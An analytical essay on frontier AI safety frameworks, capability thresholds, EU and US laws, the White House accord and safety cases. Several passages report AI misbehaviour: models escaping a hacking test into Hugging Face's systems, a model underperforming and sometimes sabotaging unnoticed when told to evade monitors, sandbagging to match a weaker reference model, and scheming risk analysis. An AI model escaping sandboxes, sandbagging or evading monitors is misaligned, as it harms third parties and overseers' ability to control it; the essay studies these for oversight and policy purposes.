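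The other policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it has confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than that developer. Google can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker mitigations. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in a footnote.

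*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new TCLs because they lead Google to start managing a risk before it becomes severe. It mostly criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when it will bring in outside experts. The two levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain how to tell these apart. The assessment suggests that Google could publish Risk Reports like Anthropic's.

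### "Cannot rule out"

Tests can leave a company unable to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the company will call an ability present if its probability is above 95% and absent if it is below 5%. A model with a 20% chance of having the ability falls between the two. Out of 100 such models, about 20 would have the ability, but the company could correctly say "we cannot rule it out" about all 100, so we learn little about any one model from that statement. The important practical question is how the company treats models in this range.

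Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though" the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company predicted that models might spend a substantial period in this state, neither demonstrably close to the threshold nor clearly below it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with acquiring biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It had run trials of how much the model helped people with this, along with expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and tests of whether the model could evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's policy also required it to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. It used the same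 tests for both thresholds, but doubt was enough to trigger the protections at the lower one, while the higher one required evidence that the model fell short.

Under Google's framework, a model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness when, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Inconclusive evidence therefore counts as reaching the threshold, which leaves no middle zone between reaching it and not reaching it. The GovAI assessment calls the definition notably vague, since Google doesn't specify which tests would decide the matter, and describes this TCL as the most important one to get right.

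Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, against the CCLs in every domain and against both TCLs. It reported no significant acceleration of the AI research process from end to end, but said some parts of the process were becoming automated while people remained involved. Google has two CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the first if it *has been used* to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so the absence of acceleration is direct evidence that Argon has not reached it. A model reaches the second if it *can* fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The continued involvement of people is weaker evidence that Argon has not reached this level, because a company may keep people in a process that no longer needs them.

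Google has a reasonable argument for relying on its own experience to judge whether a model could greatly accelerate AI research. In most fields, outsiders may try harder than the company's testers to bring out a model's abilities. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it should be among the first to notice if a model had this ability.

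OpenAI's Astra model went from possibly to definitely reaching the Critical level of cyber capability in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

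OpenAI's framework has no general "act as though" clause, but it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI is also supposed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Pausing some activities was a response to doubt. The stricter rule, to halt further development until the standards exist, applies to models that have reached the Critical level.

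On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached a cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

The evidence came from tests of very different value. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the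 browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

These last results are close to demonstration tests and are much stronger evidence than the perfect score. They still don't strictly establish either condition, because breaking into one browser and one operating system doesn't show an ability to break into *many* critical systems. OpenAI had to infer the rest. The inference is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, and a mistake in this direction would mainly have lost OpenAI some time and led it to add unnecessary protection.

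The decision to release the model needed a separate judgement about safeguards. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from developing such attacks and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, leaving 8.5% for filters and account monitoring to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI may have settled the safeguard requirements internally some time before, but outsiders learned of them only when it announced that Astra had met them.

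OpenAI released Astra two days later, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests unnoticed and sometimes get away with sabotage. In ordinary tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. OpenAI considered the remaining risk small enough to accept, which is a weaker claim than saying the model was harmless.

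### What rules about release leave out

A rule that permits deployment only if the risk is sufficiently low has a logical loophole, because a company that hasn't deployed a model satisfies the rule automatically, whatever the model is doing inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of their test environment. The models, which did not include Astra, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, and that it has since deactivated the unreleased model.

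OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. For such models, its framework requires secure development, protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against misalignment before *large-scale* internal deployment. A test run is neither kind of deployment, and testers often switch off a model's safeguards. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards that its public products already had and that would have protected the rest of the internet.

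OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the gap arose. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, and extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

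The new monitoring has its own rule for uncertain cases. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is similar to Anthropic's version 2.2, under which uncertainty led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's rule applies while the model is running, whether or not there is any plan to release it.

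The other companies' rules have similar gaps. At its misuse thresholds, Google requires deployment mitigations only for external deployment. At its AI research thresholds, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that large-scale internal deployments can also pose a risk. A hacking test on an unreleased model might still fall outside both requirements. Anthropic's four break-ins also happened during tests without the usual filters.

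OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies even before release, which is why Astra's development slowed while the model was still unreleased. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after first saying that Astra might have reached that level, the company had still only promised the update.

### The clauses that come closest to making a pass enough

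Three passages in these policies come close to treating a negative result as sufficient. One is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, where Anthropic considered a model's failure to reach an earlier checkpoint "sufficient to rule out" both of its thresholds for automated research. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This is the reasoning of a component test, in which a model that can't do these tasks can't replace a researcher. If the testers have measured the ability correctly, this is a sound argument that the model is below those two thresholds. The argument doesn't apply to biological weapons or to how the model behaves, and it stops being useful once models reach the checkpoint.

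OpenAI's wording is more cautious. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below the thresholds set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model lacks High or Critical capability, and it may also ask for deeper investigation. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score alone can't establish an upper limit. High scores aren't decisive either, because the group's determination also depends on how sound the tests were and on the rest of the evidence.

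Google's clause goes furthest, because Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment indicates that a model has reached no CCL or TCL. The justification relies on necessary conditions. Google defines its CCLs as the minimal abilities a model needs to cause severe harm in the main foreseeable ways, so a model without them should be unable to cause severe harm in those ways.

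Under the clause, a negative *assessment* is sufficient for Google to permit release. An assessment is broader than a test, since it can also draw on outside evaluations, expert judgement and experience after release. Google may still have missed a route to harm or failed to bring out an ability, and it describes its assessments as partly subjective. A reader told that a new Gemini model has reached no CCL or TCL can infer that Google's rules allow its release. To infer that the model is safe, they would have to accept the list of routes to harm, the measurements and Google's view of how much risk is acceptable.

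## What laws and official bodies infer from thresholds and tests

Companies can revise the safety frameworks they write, but not the laws that the European Union, California and New York have passed. These laws also depend on thresholds and tests. Lawmakers had to decide which models to cover before anyone had tested them, and what developers must do with the test results.

### The EU's compute threshold

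The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, who must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The class includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is hard to establish whether a new model has such capabilities, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

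A presumption is a rule about what to assume until someone shows otherwise. Courts in many countries presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. The absence is sufficient for the presumption, but it doesn't guarantee that the person is dead, and evidence that the person is alive rebuts the presumption. The AI Act's presumption is rebuttable in the same way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can reject the argument if the developer hasn't substantiated it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but only on whether the extra duties apply.

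Crossing the line isn't necessary for those duties either, because Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors that the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters and the size of the training data as well as compute.

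The Act can therefore correct both kinds of error, since developers can rebut false alarms and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. Rebuttal will probably work better, because a developer who is wrongly covered has a strong reason to say so, while one who is wrongly left out does not, and the Commission has to notice the model by itself.

The main advantage of compute as a measure is that developers know it early. They plan and pay for the computation before training starts, but can't run a dangerous-capability evaluation until the model exists. For this reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it.

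### Whether compute still tracks ability

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls the figure an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. Under the recital, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk.

In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) described the EU's threshold as capturing all of the frontier models of the day, which was debatable even then. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 with some further training, came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics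 and programming tests in January 2025. Whether R1 matched the most advanced models is arguable, but the threshold was clearly at least close to missing one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provided better evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that most recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

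Models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations can still be well over the EU's line of 10²⁵, so this doesn't show that the EU's line misses them. The statement matters more in California and New York, whose laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below that figure, crossing it is not necessary for being at the frontier. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the statement does not mean compute has stopped mattering. Among models trained by the same methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. That relationship no longer holds when regulators use one fixed number to compare models from different years or from companies with different methods.

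Two trends give opposing reasons to change the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and as those improve, more of the models above a fixed threshold fall short of them, which is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, though this may be too high if outsiders have generally been overestimating compute. That many models could hardly all be among the most advanced. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier number of models each year, but would be harder for developers to predict.

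### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

Compute determines only which models get the extra duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can carry them out. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

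For each of these, the developer defines *risk tiers*, which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and with what safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but have to set it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release date approaches.

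Before making this comparison, the developer has to add a *safety margin* to the test results, because the model's abilities may improve after the test, testers may have failed to bring out its best performance, and attackers may get round its safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60 and the model scores 45. If a larger token budget could add 12 points, about what AISI found on hard exam questions, and better tools could add another five, the developer should plan for a score of 62 and treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Anthropic gave up its own fixed margin in 2024 because it could not justify the number.

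The developer also has to judge the overall risk, which doesn't follow from judging each risk separately. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of disaster from each of the four risks, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.9%, which the developer might not accept.

A developer who follows the Code develops, uses or releases a model only if it has found both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. This avoids the loophole in rules that cover only release. Acceptability is a necessary condition, and a low test score is one of several ways to support it. The Code also requires developers to look ahead, and METR (2025) has published a template for a company framework, based mainly on the Code, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

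### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

One clause in the Code gives test scores a more direct role. A developer can treat a new model as *similarly safe or safer* with respect to one risk by comparing it with a reference model whose risk it has already found acceptable. Roughly, three things must hold:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
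2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, fairly quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that would be expected to raise the risk.

If these conditions hold, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk. Without this exemption, a small update to an existing model would need the same outside testing as a new flagship model, which would use up the time of the few people qualified to do it.

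The second condition alone would be a poor guide. Two models that both score 98% on a saturated benchmark count as equal, though one may be far more capable on harder work. A model that sandbags could also match the scores of a weaker reference. The third condition is meant to cover these cases, but it depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that has run only quick benchmarks may not know much. Any mistake in the original assessment also carries over to the comparison. If the testers missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, every model they compare with it can have the same ability.

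### Whether following the Code is enough for the law

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a tool developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Code's drafters call the safety chapter "a way of complying" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer may therefore comply in another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet the Act's obligations.

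The European Commission (2025) also tells developers that they "can rely on this chapter to comply", which sounds like a promise that following it is sufficient, but the Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that follows the Code has strong support in a dispute with the regulator but could still lose, for instance if it followed every procedure but based its tiers on bad assumptions. Complying with the Act is also not the same as having a safe model.

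### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required any developer that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses test results to choose safeguards, and how it uses outside evaluators.

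SB 53 does not specify where the thresholds should be or how low the risk must be before release. Following the framework is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A developer that promises strong filters on any model that could help a novice make a virus, then releases such a model without them, has broken the law even if nobody is harmed. Another developer may comply in full by publishing a lax threshold and testing its model against it honestly, yet still release a dangerous model.

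The law does offer some protection against overstated claims. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that cited a clean run of 50 easy questions as proof that its model can't help with weapons might struggle to defend that claim. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size, though the publicity might hurt it more.

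Before releasing a new frontier model, such a developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. This duty applies to each model separately, so SB 53 would not require the report for a leading Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, even if another model made Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but by choice. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, so the state could reconsider the 10²⁶ figure.

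New York came closer to requiring safety. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Acceptable risk would have been a necessary condition for deployment, whatever the company's own framework allowed. A court would have had to decide what risk is unreasonable, and good test results would have been evidence on that question but would not have settled it.

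Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and, like California's law, requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than 15 days, and New York is setting up an office to oversee them.

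There is a case for the weaker version. If nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well, developers have to guess what a ban on unreasonable risk prohibits, while a duty to publish at least produces the information that a better law would need. But because the law allows poor frameworks, the public then depends on someone reading them critically.

### What an auditor would certify under the White House accord

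President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team that verifies the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The auditor has the narrow task of assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord at length.

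Accountants distinguish between whether a control works as designed and whether the design is good enough. Suppose a company designs its filter to catch 90% of requests for help with weapons, and an auditor confirms that it does. The auditor can issue a clean report even though one request in ten gets through. To infer that the model is safe, a reader would also have to assume that 90% is adequate, which the accord doesn't require the auditor to examine.

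The signatories claim too much when they say the four layers will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". An audit of the controls doesn't establish that. In the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor could have operated as intended and still missed the attack.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a different problem, which is that nobody has defined who may conduct these audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from formal standards, but the gap is real, since an evaluator could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

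The dates agreed in December add little about content. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor and one of 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract a month before its standards are due, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish.

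### What compliance is enough for

Each of these laws and agreements makes some condition sufficient for a purpose narrower than an official finding that a model is safe, but none makes passing a test sufficient for that finding.

| Instrument | What is enough | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | The extra duties apply, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
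| EU Code of Practice as a whole | Following its commitments | Strong but not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act |
| EU Code, "similarly safe" clause | Scores no higher than a reference model's, and no known reason to expect more risk | Skipping outside evaluation for that risk |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Publishing a framework with the required contents and following it | Meeting the framework duty |
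| White House accord | Putting the four layers in place | Keeping a voluntary promise |

The Code's "similarly safe" clause is the only entry in which low scores directly benefit a developer, and they are only one of its three conditions.

### What official testers claim for their own results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and has technical staff that most regulators lack, but it has chosen not to certify models. In its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, AISI wrote that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". AISI is also not a regulator, so its test results neither authorise a model's release nor prevent it.

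There are good technical reasons for a public body not to certify models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* objects to reducing a model's ability to a single number, such as a benchmark score or a pass or fail, because the number doesn't show how much computation the testers allowed. Changing that limit even changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. A certificate would have to specify the computing budget, the tools and the model version, and it would not cover a user with a larger budget.

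A drawback of this policy is that companies will still call models safe when the best-qualified testers won't, and companies are less independent. In practice, AISI responds by publishing specific findings, such as how many hours its experts needed to break a safeguard, and leaving others to decide whether that is enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice or how much risk it poses. It also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

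Tests can overstate or understate risk. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial got less help from their models than benchmark scores suggested, while Anthropic's audits did not reveal the risk of break-ins as serious as those that followed. The EU's safety margins can only partly address this problem. A developer can add points to a model's score to allow for weak elicitation, but adding points to a biology exam score does not account for recklessness like that of Mythos 5.

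## How several insufficient tests can be combined into a safety case

When no single test can show that a model is safe, a developer can try to combine several, so that one covers what another misses. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

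*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the use of safety cases spread. Regulators used to give companies design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following rules led companies to look properly for their own hazards. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, so readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

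### Claims, arguments and evidence

The developer begins with a *top claim* and specifies the context in which it holds. Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch that they don't vouch for. Its context is a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use, and its top claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case expires, and the developer has to write a new one, once better prompting and tools have improved the model by more than the developer expected for one year.

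The developer then divides the top claim into narrower *sub-claims* and puts evidence under each, such as test results or an outside red team's report. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. This argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If that evidence were a low test score, a reader would still need to know why a model with that score couldn't help with such an attack.

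Finally, the developer records doubts that, if true, would defeat a step in the argument. Engineers call these *defeaters*. One defeater for a low score is that the testers may have stopped the model too early. The developer can answer it with another test or leave it open for readers to see. An independent reviewer then examines the case, and a board or a regulator decides what to do.

### Mackie's condition

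In a 1965 analysis of causes, the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a kind of condition that fits the role of a test result in a safety case. Investigators may say that a short circuit caused a house fire, but a short circuit can't burn down a house by itself. There also had to be flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient for the fire, and the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. But the set was not necessary, because an arsonist could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

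A low score on hacking tasks can have the same role. It is insufficient by itself because it shows inability only together with other premises, such as that the testers tried hard enough. Those premises show nothing about this model without the low score. The whole set is also unnecessary, since the developer might justify a release by relying on safeguards instead. The two cases are alike only in structure, because the short circuit helped to cause the fire, but a low score doesn't make a model safe. In a safety case, "sufficient" also usually means enough for a stated level of confidence.

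People often call a test "necessary but not sufficient" for safety when its result is necessary for only one argument for safety. If the model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities, the argument from inability fails, but an argument from safeguards may still hold. Reviewers can also use Mackie's condition to find redundant results, by removing a result and checking whether the argument gets weaker. Removing a third hacking benchmark barely weakens the argument if that benchmark misses the same things as the first two.

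### A case about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model online for a year. The top claim of its safety case is that the release will not substantially raise the risk of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The case has four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability: the model can't quickly break into well-defended systems | Low scores on hard hacking tasks, with a wide margin | An attacker may spend far more on computing than the testers did |
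| Effective safeguards: getting past the filters takes an expert at least a week | Hours that red-teamers needed for each break | Someone may post a working jailbreak online |
| Secure weights: no likely attacker can steal the model | Attempted break-ins by hired testers | An employee may copy the weights |
| Fast response: the company stops an attacker within two days | Drills in which staff pose as attackers | An attacker may spread the work over many accounts |

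The developer has to work out how the sub-claims combine before attaching numbers to them. Suppose the ability claim were much stronger, so that even after fine-tuning the model was no more useful to an attacker than tools everyone already has. The filters could then fail and a thief could take the weights with little effect on this risk. Limited ability (A) would be an alternative to the sub-claims about safeguards (S), weights (W) and response (R), and the top claim would follow from A or (S and W and R).

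Clymer and colleagues give a rule with the same structure for models that might copy themselves across the internet. Such a model is likely to be safe if it can't copy itself without help, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough.

The ability claim in the table is weaker. This model can help with attacks on ordinary systems, so the developer needs filters to slow attackers down, a quick response to catch them before they finish, and secure weights so that nobody can bypass both. The argument also still depends on the model's limited ability, because a two-day response is fast enough only if the model can't help someone break into a bank in an afternoon.

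Suppose each of the four sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their individual 5% chances of being false, which is 20%. This limit is called the *union bound*, and it holds however the sub-claims are related. So the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 95%.

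The developer can also use the union bound to decide how much doubt to allow about each claim. To be 95% confident that all four are true, it can allow doubts that add up to five percentage points, and these don't have to be equal. It might allow two points for the safeguards, which are hard to test, and one for each of the others.

Mistaking a necessary sub-claim for an alternative makes the case look far stronger than it is. If limited ability were enough by itself, and the other three sub-claims were enough together, the case would fail only if both arguments failed. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 5% × 14%, or about 0.7%, instead of 19%. Assuming independence is also more dangerous for alternatives than for necessary sub-claims. A model that is better at hacking than its tests suggested may also be better at helping people get round its filters, so both arguments would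 fail at once.

A 19% doubt about the case adds less than 19 percentage points to the risk of a severe attack, because a false sub-claim would not always lead to one. If it did so one time in 100, the doubt would add about 0.2 percentage points. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so by that standard the developer would still need to reduce the risk.

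### A missing sub-claim

All four sub-claims are about malicious users, so the case leaves out the possibility that the model will break into somebody's system without one, as Claude models did during hacking exercises in 2026. Suppose there is a 70% chance that this model won't do so while working for honest customers, and that this is independent of the rest. Then there is only a 57% chance that everything the top claim depends on is true. The developer's calculation still gives 81% because it doesn't include this risk.

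Testing the listed sub-claims further can increase the error. If the developer raises its confidence in each to 99.9%, the calculation gives 99.6%, while the correct figure rises only to 70%.

The calculation gives the chance that all four sub-claims are true. The mistake is to treat this as a minimum for the chance that the top claim is true, which it is only if the four are jointly sufficient. The textbook author who forgot that a deaf person can't hear a Walkman also treated an incomplete list of conditions as sufficient. Developers can add "this list is complete" as a fifth sub-claim with its own uncertainty. This shows readers the assumption, but it won't help developers find what is missing. Clymer and colleagues add that some dangers arise only when systems interact, so developers need to look for these after assessing each system separately.

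### Proposals for frontier AI

Much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on two papers from 2024. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of them, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

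For AI, deference would mean trusting a credible AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. The cyber case uses only inability and control, and its gap concerned trustworthiness.

The other paper, by Buhl and colleagues, deals more with how companies and regulators would use safety cases. They say a safety case has to show both that the developer followed its own safety framework and why a model that satisfies the framework poses an acceptable risk. That explanation is close to what Anthropic now calls a "strong argument". Buhl and colleagues concede that reviewing a case takes judgement, so a bad one will sometimes get through.

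Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the idea to *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes the harm, if it does)

A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the model can't scheme. It can also argue that the third is low, either because the model couldn't do serious harm even without restrictions or because control measures would stop it. Any one of these arguments can be enough, since one factor near zero brings the product near zero. Evidence of alignment would lower the second factor, but Balesni and colleagues use it only as support because they think the science is too immature.

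If the three factors are 80%, 10% and 5%, the risk is 0.4%. A developer who doesn't trust its alignment audits can set the second factor to 100%. This raises the estimate to 4%, but the estimate no longer depends on the least reliable evidence.

Both kinds of inability argument have become harder to make since 2024. Balesni and colleagues wrote that year that the leading models were already close to being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires. A model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra could also do serious harm if it schemed. Developers of such models therefore depend mainly on control measures, and have to show that these would work against a model trying to defeat them.

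*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make writing safety cases more systematic by classifying the claims, arguments and evidence that developers use and providing reusable templates. It tries the method on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. The paper starts from the premise that older safety case practice doesn't fit AI well, because engineers build an aircraft's control system to a specification, while developers find out what a language model can do after training it.

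Evaluators also often lack an agreed right answer to score a model against. They may then argue that the model is no worse than the people or software already doing the job, although nobody may ever have certified those either. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not learn when the supplier changes that model, so its safety case could describe a system no longer in use. Lee and colleagues want developers to link their claims to live measurements and update the case continually. This would keep the evidence current, but a person would still have to check whether the argument holds for the changed model.

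### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

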